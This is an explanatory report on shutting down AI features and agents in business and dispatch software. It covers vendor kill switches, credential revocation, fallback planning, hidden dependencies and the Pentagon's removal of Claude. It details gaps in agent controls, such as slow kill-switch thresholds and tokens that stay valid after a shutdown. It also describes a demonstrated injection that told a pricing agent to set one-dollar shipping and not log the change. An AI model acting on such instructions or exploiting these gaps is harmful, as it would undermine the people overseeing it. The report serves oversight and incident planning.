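| Salesforce opportunity scoring | Off | Its own setting | Other Einstein features, and possibly old scores |
| HubSpot lead scores | The customer creates each score | Turning off that score | The last value on each record |
| Microsoft's sales features in Office | On | "Org settings" in the admin center | Old banners, the Outlook add-in and the Teams app |

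### Why agents need more than a setting

A summary takes seconds to produce, so it usually doesn't matter if one finishes just after the administrator turns the feature off. An agent may work for much longer, use its own credentials and change many records. Stopping it properly means canceling the current run, blocking new ones, revoking the agent's credentials and undoing its changes.

In ServiceNow, an employee can cancel an AI agent's run without administrator rights by opening the menu on the agent's card and choosing "Cancel". If the run is stuck, an administrator can end the underlying process or cancel the run in the database table that lists runs.

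Cancelling a running AI agent doesn't always work as users expect. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent* (2025), a discussion on ServiceNow's forum, a developer asked how to cancel test runs in progress. One had ended only after a timeout. In February 2026 the developer reported that an "End Flow" button sometimes appeared, but not while the agent was waiting for more information. A waiting agent isn't changing anything, but it could resume when somebody answers.

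To block new runs, an administrator can deactivate the agent's trigger (the event that starts it, such as a new support request) and switch the agent's status to "Off". Both steps are necessary, but neither cancels a run that has already begun.

ServiceNow also has a kill switch, but it does not act immediately. It detects triggers that keep starting an agent on the same records, a fault that can run up large bills. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) explains that a scheduled job checks for this once a day. By default, it only sends warning emails. If an administrator changes the mode to "enforce", it disables the trigger on the third consecutive day.

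With the default thresholds, the kill switch acts only after the trigger has fired at least 5 times on each of at least 25 records, on 3 days in a row, which is at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 runs. It would never act on an agent that sent one wrong message to each of 10,000 customers, because no record would set off the trigger more than once. The kill switch is useful for controlling spending, but companies shouldn't rely on it in an emergency.

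ServiceNow's second kill switch, which is closer to what most people would expect, is part of AI Control Tower, a product for overseeing a company's AI. It can deactivate and reinstate ServiceNow's own agents and those on certain Amazon and Google cloud services, though support for Google's is limited, according to ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025). In autumn 2026, ServiceNow added support for agents on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and a role that lets security staff stop an agent without full control of the product, according to its *AI Control Tower release notes* (2026).

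ServiceNow promotes Control Tower as a way to govern AI across a whole company. When ServiceNow presented the expansion in May, the technology news site Techzine (2026) doubted that vendors of business software would open their platforms enough for an outside company to stop their agents. The list of supported platforms supports that doubt so far. For example, Control Tower can discover AI in Salesforce, but ServiceNow doesn't list Salesforce among the platforms where the kill switch works.

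Even on supported platforms, a person or an automatic check has to detect the problem first. In an autumn 2026 update, ServiceNow turned off several automatic checks by default to reduce AI usage. These include checks for agents departing from their goals and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI reads. Customers who upgrade keep their existing settings, but new customers have to turn these checks on.

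### Revoking credentials and undoing changes

Blocking an agent in one program may leave it with valid credentials for others. Many agents use tokens that expire after a set time. ServiceNow can revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta, a company that manages sign-ins.

Okta also has a kill switch, but an administrator has to operate it manually, as suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger it. The administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. If a token lasts an hour, the agent could keep changing records for most of that hour.

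MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, offers finer control. Its Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a conversation, one agent or everything in a tenant. MuleSoft says that a stopped agent can't get around the block through another MuleSoft gateway, and that each stop leaves a record of who intervened and when. The product works by blocking the agent's traffic, so a customer should check that all of that traffic goes through MuleSoft.

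MuleSoft also promises that one click on "Restore" returns an agent to its earlier state "without manual data repair". This makes it less disruptive to stop an agent on suspicion alone. But restoring the agent doesn't undo changes it already made to customers' records.

Undoing those changes is usually the hardest step. At its May event, ServiceNow demonstrated an attack in which an agent that sets prices was told to charge one dollar for shipping and not to log the change. Control Tower detected the attack and, with an administrator's approval, shut the agent down. In a real company, staff would also have to restore the correct price and decide how to handle any orders placed in the meantime. If the agent hadn't logged the change, they would need another record of what it had done. Companies should therefore keep the history of changes in the database itself, where the agent can't edit it.

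### What agent vendors document

It's often hard to tell from public information whether an agent can be stopped. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, 13 of which are enterprise platforms. These were the agents, out of 95 candidates, that could act with little supervision, were publicly available and met a threshold for public interest or for their developer's size or importance.

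The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, including how users could stop it. They used documentation, websites, published papers and demonstrations, and opened accounts where they could, but they didn't test the agents' behaviour. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct mistakes, but they gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

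Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that can act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating work between programs. Some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop all agents or withdraw the agent from use. A company on such a platform has to interrupt agents that are working properly to stop one that isn't, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

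These figures show only whether a way to stop each agent is documented. An agent may have a working stop that isn't documented, and a documented button may fail, as the developer on ServiceNow's forum found. The index also describes the agents at the end of 2025. ServiceNow has since added its Control Tower kill switch, and in March 2026 it made n8n's agents discoverable in Control Tower, but n8n isn't on the list of platforms where the switch works. Customers of the four vendors should ask for current instructions and test them on a harmless agent.

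HubSpot's customers can also limit the risk by keeping Breeze's default setting, which requires a person's approval before an agent acts. Staff can then refuse each action, even if they can't find a button that stops the whole run. Customers can change this setting when they create an agent, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

### The Salesloft Drift shutdown

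In August 2025, software companies cut off Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, for all its customers at once. Drift talked to visitors on companies' websites and could pass their details to Salesforce, using tokens it held for each customer's Salesforce tenant. According to Google's threat researchers, attackers stole these tokens and used them to export data from Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August.

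On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also read email in a small number of Workspace accounts. It revoked the tokens involved and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. Salesforce disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products the same day. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, and Salesforce restored the connections to Salesloft's other products on 7 September.

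The chatbot's AI hadn't malfunctioned, but the platform companies would have responded in much the same way if it had. They could protect every customer at once, including those that hadn't heard about the attack, but they also cut off customers whose data the attackers had never touched. Those customers had no say in when the service would return.

Revoking the tokens didn't recover the stolen data, so customers still had to search their logs for signs of access, work out which records the attackers had copied, and replace any passwords or keys those records contained. Google advised them to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

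## Turning off AI in dispatch software

Before a dispatch centre turns off AI in its software, someone has to arrange for people to take over the AI's work. Calls keep coming in and crews need to know where to go next, so the centre can't wait a day while someone sorts out the settings, as salespeople usually can when their company turns off lead scoring.

Dispatch software covers the steps between a request for help and the arrival of a person or vehicle. In an emergency centre, call takers enter the caller's location and problem into a computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system and set a priority. The system tracks available vehicles, and a dispatcher chooses one and sends it the details. Repair companies, home-care services and transport firms follow similar steps, though they can plan more of their trips in advance.

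AI can now help with each of these steps. In US 911 emergency call centres, it can transcribe and translate calls and answer non-emergency ones. It can also pick out keywords related to threats or medical emergencies and suggest what the call taker should do, according to *Motorola Solutions Launches Role-Based AI Assist Suites for Public Safety Agencies*. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI.

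Some of this AI comes bundled with other software. Motorola Solutions, which sells emergency communications systems, builds an AI assistant into its VESTA NXT call-handling software.

### Optional aids and optimisers

Turning off an optional aid, such as live transcription, slows the work, but the call taker can still hear the caller and take notes. Turning off suggested priorities also slows the work, but staff can still set priorities if a person was already making the final choice. An optimiser is a program that searches for the schedule that best meets a chosen goal. If an organisation relies on one to assign its crews and turns it off, it will have no next schedule until someone makes one.

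Microsoft offers both kinds in Dynamics 365 Field Service, its software for companies that send out technicians. The Scheduling Operations Agent is an optional aid. According to Microsoft, a dispatcher can right-click a technician's name and select "Suggest schedule". *Optimize multiple resources with Scheduling Operations Agent* (2026) explains that the dispatcher can then compare the proposal with the current schedule before applying it.

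Resource Scheduling Optimization can run automatically on a schedule. Microsoft's *Create optimization schedules in Resource Scheduling Optimization* gives the example of a run at 1 a.m. on weekdays, so that the schedule is ready when the team starts work. If an administrator turned the software off the evening before, crews would presumably keep their existing bookings, but new jobs would wait until a dispatcher assigned them. Optimisers can use conventional mathematics instead of a trained model, so an organisation that wants "no AI" has to decide whether to count optimisers as AI.

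### Controls in emergency call centres

Motorola's Non-Emergency Call Agent talks to callers and either answers their questions or transfers them. Centres control its use mainly through call routing. According to Motorola Solutions' *Non-Emergency Call Agent*, a centre can send non-emergency calls straight to the AI, let them wait in the staff queue first, or use the AI only at certain times or when call volume is high. Staff configure the product in CommandCentral Admin.

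Motorola's fact sheet doesn't document an off setting for the AI. A centre can presumably stop the AI by routing every call to a person, but it should ask Motorola to confirm this and then make a test call. It should also ask what happens to callers who are talking to the AI when the routing changes.

Motorola Solutions' *Non-Emergency Call Agent* (2026) lists the events that make the AI transfer a call to a person, including signs of an emergency, repeated calls, long silences, long calls and a request from the caller. These transfers protect individual callers while the AI is working properly. If a fault made it miss signs of an emergency, the centre would need someone with the authority to reroute all calls.

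Snohomish County 911, a centre in Washington State, planned to introduce a similar service from the company Aurelian in late 2024. SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024) describes a "Fallback Assurance", in which the AI, if it can't fully deal with a call, tells the caller that staff will follow up. This covers individual calls, but the slides don't describe an off switch or a procedure for losing the whole service, though they do mention that changes can be made almost immediately. The AI also sends staff a digital card with a transcript of each non-emergency call, so after turning it off, staff would still have to work through the remaining cards and make any promised calls.

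The Orleans Parish Communications District (OPCD), which runs New Orleans's 911 centre, has also used AI since 2023 for repeated reports of car crashes. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI answers only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any answer other than "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. OPCD doesn't describe an off switch, though sending every call to the human queue would have the same effect.

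Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* gives a looser account, in which anyone calling from within 200 metres of a crash goes straight to the AI. It also reports that during the Bourbon Street terrorist attack, the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person. OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, said the incident was classified as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

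If the AI works only after someone has reported a crash, it is unclear how it could have answered the first calls. Someone may already have reported another crash nearby, or the rules may have been different then. Either way, a centre that limits AI to routine calls can't be sure in advance which calls are routine.

### Controls in field-service software

The switch for the Scheduling Operations Agent is in the Field Service app's Resources area, under Scheduling Parameters > Resource Scheduling > Agents, according to Microsoft's *Set up the Scheduling Operations Agent (preview)*. The agent is still a preview feature, so the switch may move. With the agent off, dispatchers can still assign jobs themselves on the schedule board.

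Companies can also protect particular bookings while leaving the agent on. Each booking has a status, and an administrator can set the agent to treat each status as "Optimize", "Do Not Move" or "Ignore". The agent may move or delete bookings under "Optimize", but it has to keep the arrival time of those under "Do Not Move". Microsoft recommends creating a status such as "Locked" that dispatchers can apply to bookings they want to preserve.

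The agent can also stop working without anyone turning it off. It uses paid messages, and when a company's quota runs out, the AI features are unavailable until the company adds more. A company that relies on the agent therefore needs a fallback for running out of messages as well as for technical failures.

According to Microsoft's *Configure Resource Scheduling Optimization*, an administrator turns on the feature by setting "Enable Resource Scheduling Optimization" to "Yes". Microsoft notes that an administrator can later disable it, which also stops it from sending address information to Bing Maps. Copilot's work order summaries have a separate setting, which Microsoft describes in *Set defaults for work orders, bookings, the schedule board, and agreements*.

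Salesforce's scheduling software for home health care runs its optimiser as a set of daily jobs. Administrators create these jobs under Field Service Settings > Optimization > Scheduled Jobs, according to Salesforce's *Set Up Recurring Jobs for Enhanced Scheduling and Optimization*. Anyone trying to stop the optimiser should check that list for every active job. ServiceMax, PTC's field-service software, leaves schedule proposals and optimised rescheduling off by default, according to PTC's *About Schedule Optimization and Project Management*.

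### London's return to manual dispatch in 1992

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the service had to return the job of choosing ambulances to its staff in 1992. Its new computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system wasn't AI, but it was designed to choose most vehicles without human involvement.

For months, staff had printed each call on paper and overridden the computer's choice of ambulance when necessary. On 26 October, managers removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room and had staff use only the vehicles the computer proposed. The software needed almost perfect information about each ambulance's location and availability, but didn't get it. It sent several ambulances to some incidents and failed to select closer vehicles for others. People called again to ask where their ambulance was, and the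 average wait for an answer peaked at about 10 minutes.

The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on 26 and 27 October, because it had done what its designers intended. A centre that waited for a crash before switching to manual dispatch would have switched too late.

On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to working semi-manually. They took calls on the computer and printed the details, then contacted the nearest ambulance station to find a vehicle and used the computer to send it. The service also put more call takers on each shift. The system no longer chose ambulances automatically, but staff kept using the parts they found useful. This partial shutdown worked reasonably well for a week.

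Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed down and then locked up. Restarting the workstations didn't help. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they hadn't lost any, took advice from senior managers, and began dispatching on paper, by radio and by telephone. Few people were calling at that hour, so there was little disruption.

A programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent a vehicle. A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up only for the fully paperless system. Nobody had tested what would happen if the main server failed while staff were using printers. If part of a system is turned off, the backup for the full system may not work with what remains.

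Newspapers and broadcasters had reported allegations that the delays had caused deaths. The inquiry said no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

The government told Parliament that the computer would stay out of use until the problems were solved (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry recommended bringing automation back in stages over up to four years. Computer proposals would return late in that process, at first only as suggestions to human dispatchers.

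### Running a fallback

A different CAD system failed at the service on New Year's Day 2017, the busiest night of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes in detail how staff used the fallback under pressure. AI wasn't involved in this failure either, and staff lost far more of the system than they would if a centre turned off only its AI.

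A fallback plan should first name someone on every shift who can order the AI turned off and who has the access to do it. Setting up Microsoft's scheduling agent, for example, requires an administrator role, which a night supervisor may not have. The 2017 reviews called for a clearer command structure, with one strategic command for simultaneous problems.

The plan should also state what would trigger turning off the AI. Useful triggers include a missed emergency, callers waiting longer than a set limit, and more than a set number of jobs without a crew. The decision may sometimes come from outside, such as through a court order, which might leave a centre little choice about the date. *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (Moss, 2026) reports that a union sued in October 2026 to stop Onondaga County, New York, from using AI to answer certain non-emergency 911 calls.

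Next, staff should route new calls to people, then take over calls in progress, and finally check for unfinished work such as promised callbacks. A field-service company should save a copy of the current schedule before it turns off an optimiser, so crews know their next jobs. If the change takes time to reach every machine, staff have to keep watching for work the AI is still doing.

In London in 2017, staff used paper forms and a card index with the same triage system as the software. This was much slower, so they concentrated on the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to NHS 111, England's non-emergency health line. Staff still couldn't keep up with the calls. The ambulance service declared a major incident and asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were busy too. It then had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered 494 of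 them.

The reviews found that the number of calls and the manual system might have delayed treatment for one patient, who died. The service didn't comment on whether the delay had affected the outcome, because an inquest was pending.

The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but recovery took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming in. The reviews recommended putting a unique number on each paper form so staff could match it to the right call later. They also recommended a full checklist before a system returns to service.

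A centre turning AI back on should likewise wait for a quiet period and enter the manual records first. It can then send the AI a few calls, or use its assignments only as suggestions, before relying on it fully. If the software uses an optimiser, staff should check whether the first automatic run could move bookings that dispatchers made by hand.

### How many people the fallback needs

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 non-emergency calls a day, AI handles 40% of them, and a person would need 6 minutes for each call:

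1,000 × 0.40 × 6 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 staff-hours a day

That fills five eight-hour shifts if call takers are on the phone the whole time. If they spend half of each shift on calls, the centre needs ten extra shifts a day. Over a week, that is 560 hours, or the work of 14 people on 40-hour contracts, without allowing for holidays or sickness. Kane's *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports that the centre in Arlington County, Virginia, has 53 full-time employees, including administrators.

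Some centres rely on AI more heavily than this example assumes. Motorola Solutions reports that the San Diego County Sheriff's Office gets 250,000 non-emergency calls a year and that the AI keeps 71% of them from reaching a dispatcher. That is about 486 calls a day, or 49 staff-hours at 6 minutes each. The staff time may be lower, because the calls include some meant for other agencies and simple questions about people in jail. SECOMM, another Washington State centre, says in *Aurelian Call Assistant* that similar agencies automate about 74% of these calls but save dispatchers only about three hours a day, which a centre might be able to cover with overtime.

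Daily totals of time saved also may not show when the work would return if the AI were turned off. Fasold estimates that the New Orleans AI saves at least two hours of call takers' time a day. OPCD says the AI answers only when every operator is busy, so without it those calls would return when nobody was free to take them.

Turning the AI off also gets harder if a centre leaves jobs unfilled because the AI is handling the work. SNO911 said it didn't plan to cut staff and wanted call takers to spend more time on 911 calls. If it keeps those call takers, it can move them back to the work the AI was doing, though 911 callers may wait longer. New Orleans would find this harder because its agency is about 40% short of full staffing, by Fasold's estimate.

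### Why an unpractised fallback decays

A fallback can stop working even if nobody changes the plan. Experienced staff leave, and their replacements may never have dispatched without the software. Paper forms go out of date as procedures change. A 2017 review found that London's training plans for CAD outages needed updating to reflect changes in operating procedures.

London's paper system couldn't handle New Year's Eve crowds, which was a larger problem than lack of practice. A drill on a quiet night wouldn't have revealed it. Staff had received regular training on the paper system, and some had used it in earlier outages. The service had also held three planned outages for practice in 2014 and two in 2015, though the review listed none for 2016.

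A planned outage that April went much better. Staff switched to paper overnight for maintenance, and when the software update failed, they stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. London Ambulance Service recorded no measurable delays in answering calls or sending ambulances, and it didn't have to divert any calls.

The reviews recommended refresher training for ambulance crews as well as control-room staff, because the control room depends on information from crews when it works on paper. They also recommended giving staff laminated cards that list the details they must write down, and having supervisors check the forms during an outage. Where possible, they wanted the service to practise working on paper before major events such as New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival.

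How often to practise was harder to settle. One recommendation was to hold an average of at least 2.5 planned outages a year, so that each of the five shift teams took part in one every two years. On that schedule, a new employee could work for almost two years without using the paper system. The service planned to run an exercise for every team in 2017.

Practising without AI should be easier than practising without the whole CAD system. A centre could send all its non-emergency calls to staff for an hour, first at a quiet time and later at a busy one, and repeat this with each shift. It should record how long 911 and non-emergency callers wait. If 911 callers start waiting too long, the supervisor can route the non-emergency calls back to the AI, and the centre will know roughly how many extra people it needs.

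## What else stops working when the AI is removed

A dispatch centre that turns off its AI knows that the calls will go back to its staff. The effects are harder to predict in most business software, because other features, automatic rules, reports and people's habits may all depend on the AI, and often nobody has written those dependencies down.

### Undeclared consumers

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because other software comes to rely on them in ways nobody planned. It uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. This can easily happen when a model writes its predictions to a database that other teams can open, because an engineer with a deadline will use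 whatever data is available.

Sculley and colleagues also described a principle that applies inside a model, which they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so removing one input can change the right weights for the rest. In their example, a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its database to ease the change. Its model still uses the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it needs.

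A model's input can come from another model. Engineers sometimes build a second model that takes the first one's prediction and learns a small correction to it, then a third on top of the second. A sales forecast built this way on a lead score could go wrong when an administrator turns the score off, even though the forecast's own switch is still on.

Programmers have tools that list which pieces of code call which others, but Sculley and colleagues noted that equivalent tools for data were far less common. They recommended labelling data sources so that a program can trace every use, and restricting access to a model's output so that nobody can use it without asking.

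The paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how common these problems are. It also concerns companies that build their own models, and a customer using a vendor's model usually knows less about it than Google's engineers know about theirs. More recent events support the argument, though, such as Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, when customers had rules that relied on its bot scores. The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 also showed how much can come to depend on a model in less than two years.

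### Four kinds of dependency

Some features turn off with the AI only because they share a setting with it, as automatic image descriptions do with Copilot in Microsoft's privacy controls. This is likely when a vendor's help page lists unrelated functions under one switch, or when several functions disappear at the same moment. The administrator should look for a narrower control. If there isn't one, the administrator should find out who uses the other functions and give those people a substitute before turning the setting off.

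An AI feature can also share a component with an ordinary function, as Copilot and ordinary search do with Microsoft's semantic index. Removing or restricting that component may cause the ordinary function to return fewer or worse results, which is easy to miss because the function still works. An administrator can catch this by writing down 20 searches with known right answers and running them before and after the change. If the results get worse, the usual remedy is to leave the component running and block only the AI feature that uses it, though this won't satisfy an organisation that objects to the component itself.

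Rules and reports can depend on the AI's output without any record that they do. For example, a rule may send applicants the AI grades highly to a recruiter, and a report may count the prospects it scores highly. When the output stops, they usually keep running with a blank or an old value. The problem shows up as an unexplained change, such as an empty queue or a count that drops to zero overnight. Each rule then needs a different input, or someone has to decide that the organisation can do without it.

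The last kind of dependency is staff relying on the AI to do the task. A sign of this is that nobody on the current staff has done the task without the AI for months, or that the written procedure begins with opening the AI's answer. Staff need to practise working without it, as dispatch centres do in their fallback drills, and to keep instructions and a few finished examples from before the AI was introduced. This dependency takes longer to fix than a rule, so it's worth checking for early.

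One feature can have all four. An assistant that summarises customer calls might share a switch with transcription, share an index with search, feed a weekly report on complaints, and have replaced the notes that staff used to take.

### Example: a lead score that goes blank

Suppose a company receives 12,000 sales leads a month, and an AI model scores each from 0 to 100. Leads that score 80 or more go to a fast queue, where a salesperson calls within an hour. The others go to a slow queue and may wait three days. About 15% of leads reach the fast queue:

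12,000 × 0.15 = 1,800 leads a month

The rule that sorts them looks like this:

```
if number(lead.score) >= 80:
    send_to(lead, fast_queue)
else:
    send_to(lead, slow_queue)
```

When an administrator turns the score off, new leads arrive with a blank score, which `number` converts to 0. Since 0 is less than 80, all 12,000 leads go to the slow queue, including the 1,800 that would have had a call within an hour. No error appears, because every step runs as written. The salespeople on the fast queue get no new leads and may think it's a quiet week.

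Sculley and colleagues listed storing predictions as plain numbers among the warning signs of a badly designed system. They thought a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how to use it. The rule can't use a bare number to distinguish a poor prospect from a lead that no model has scored.

The same blank score could do more damage in other rules. If the company automatically deletes leads that score below 10, it will now delete every new lead. A report on average scores might leave out the blanks and look normal.

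The administrator can find the rule beforehand by searching for the name of the score field in rules, reports, email templates, exports and the settings of connected programs. Some products can list everywhere a field appears, but the list may not cover a spreadsheet that someone downloads every Friday. The administrator can also check the access log for accounts that read the field, covering at least a full month to include month-end jobs.

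The most direct way to check a rule that sends high-scoring leads to a fast queue is to copy 100 recent leads into a test system as new records, without their scores, and count where they go. About 15 would normally reach the fast queue, but under this rule none will without a score. The records have to be new because old ones may keep their last score, as HubSpot's do. An old lead with a score of 90 would still go to the fast queue, and the rule would seem to work.

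The company then needs a rule that doesn't use the score. Suppose that last month 1,100 leads asked for a price quote and 900 came from companies with more than 200 employees, with 200 leads in both groups. A rule that accepts either would select 1,100 + 900 − 200 = 1,800 leads, the same number as before:

```
if lead.asked_for_quote or lead.employees > 200:
    send_to(lead, fast_queue)
elif lead.employees is blank:
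    send_to(lead, check_by_hand)
else:
    send_to(lead, slow_queue)
```

The middle condition stops the new rule from repeating the old fault, since the number of employees can be blank too.

Selecting 1,800 leads keeps the workload the same, but the new rule may pick leads that are less likely to buy. The company could take last year's leads and count how many of the eventual buyers each rule would have sent to the fast queue. This comparison favours the score, because high-scoring leads got a call within an hour, which may have helped to sell the product. Sculley and colleagues described this as a feedback loop, in which a model influences its own future training data, and suggested adding some randomness. The company could send a small random share of leads to the fast queue whatever their score, and compare the rules on those leads alone.

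Finally, the company should set an alert on the size of the fast queue. At 400 leads a day, about 60 should reach it. If the number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is √(400 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 7, so it would almost never fall below 30. With an alert at 30, the company would find the fault after one day and about 60 misplaced leads, whereas with a monthly report it might not find it until 1,800 leads had been misplaced. Weekends and holidays would need their own limits.

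### Removing Claude from US defence systems

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but those that used Claude more heavily, such as the Defense Department, had six months. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's chief information officer told its components on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September.

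Some civilian agencies cut access to Anthropic's AI within days. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and Treasury staff had lost access to Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March, with the shutdown already under way, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

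The Defense Department's best-known dependency on Claude was in the Maven Smart System, software from the data-analysis company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters, for its article *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, that the system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its own program. Another model can read the same prompts, but someone has to check whether its answers are as good.

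Early estimates of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Anthropic's products varied widely. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the products then used in operations in Iran. Systems on military networks also need security approval. One contractor told Air Force Times that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

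Many staff didn't want to change. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. Developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff had gone back to doing such searches by hand in Excel, which worked but was slower. The head of IT at one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

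Others expected an easy change, including a source close to Palantir who said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and worked more like a chatbot than an agent, which partly supports that view.

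Kahn still expected the change to be slow, since even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. She was also concerned about staff who had used Claude for months and learned which of its answers needed a second look. With a different model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's.

Maven switched models faster than the longer estimates suggested. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael put the department's overall progress at about 90% and expected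 to finish by the end of the month.

The department therefore missed its deadline. The figure had already been 90% on 26 August, according to the Russian news report *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (BFM.ru), so the last tenth apparently took longer. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude, but the time from 1 September to the BBC's report is about five weeks.

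Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models, and that application developers choose among them. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

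Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success. Palantir sells the ability to switch models, and Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic. Neither man compared speed or errors before and after the change. An unnamed official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the lack of functions such as agents and access to email, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of removing Claude.

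The people who called the swap simple and those who called it painful were probably talking about different parts of the job. Installing another model may be quick if the software was built to accept several, a design Sculley and colleagues recommended in 2015. They observed that code written around a general-purpose package tends to tie a system to that package's peculiarities, and that a common interface makes it easier to switch packages. Other parts, such as approvals, prompts, agents and habits, take longer. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

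Unlike many business customers, the department could also keep each copy of Claude running until a replacement was ready. Anthropic couldn't shut down the copies already running on defence systems, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and it had offered to help with the move. In May, by contrast, Microsoft chose when its older setting for Anthropic's models stopped working.

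Courts have disagreed about whether the Defense Department acted lawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

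Going into December 2026, one designation still stood and Anthropic was contesting it. A win wouldn't by itself put Claude back into Maven, because Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers. But it could make a return possible, and contractors had to plan for that from the start. In March they were weighing whether to move quickly to another company or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

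### A shutdown that left the work behind

Sometimes an AI feature has created work before someone turns it off. One example is the broker-dealer that shut down its email-review system, though the only source is a consultant, Robert Kirk, who didn't name the firm or give dates.

According to Kirk's account in TechTarget, the trouble began when the firm enabled a function that associates related words and phrases, which took the system beyond its approved list. "What went into production was not what had been reviewed," Kirk said. After the shutdown, people still had to check the millions of emails the system had already flagged.

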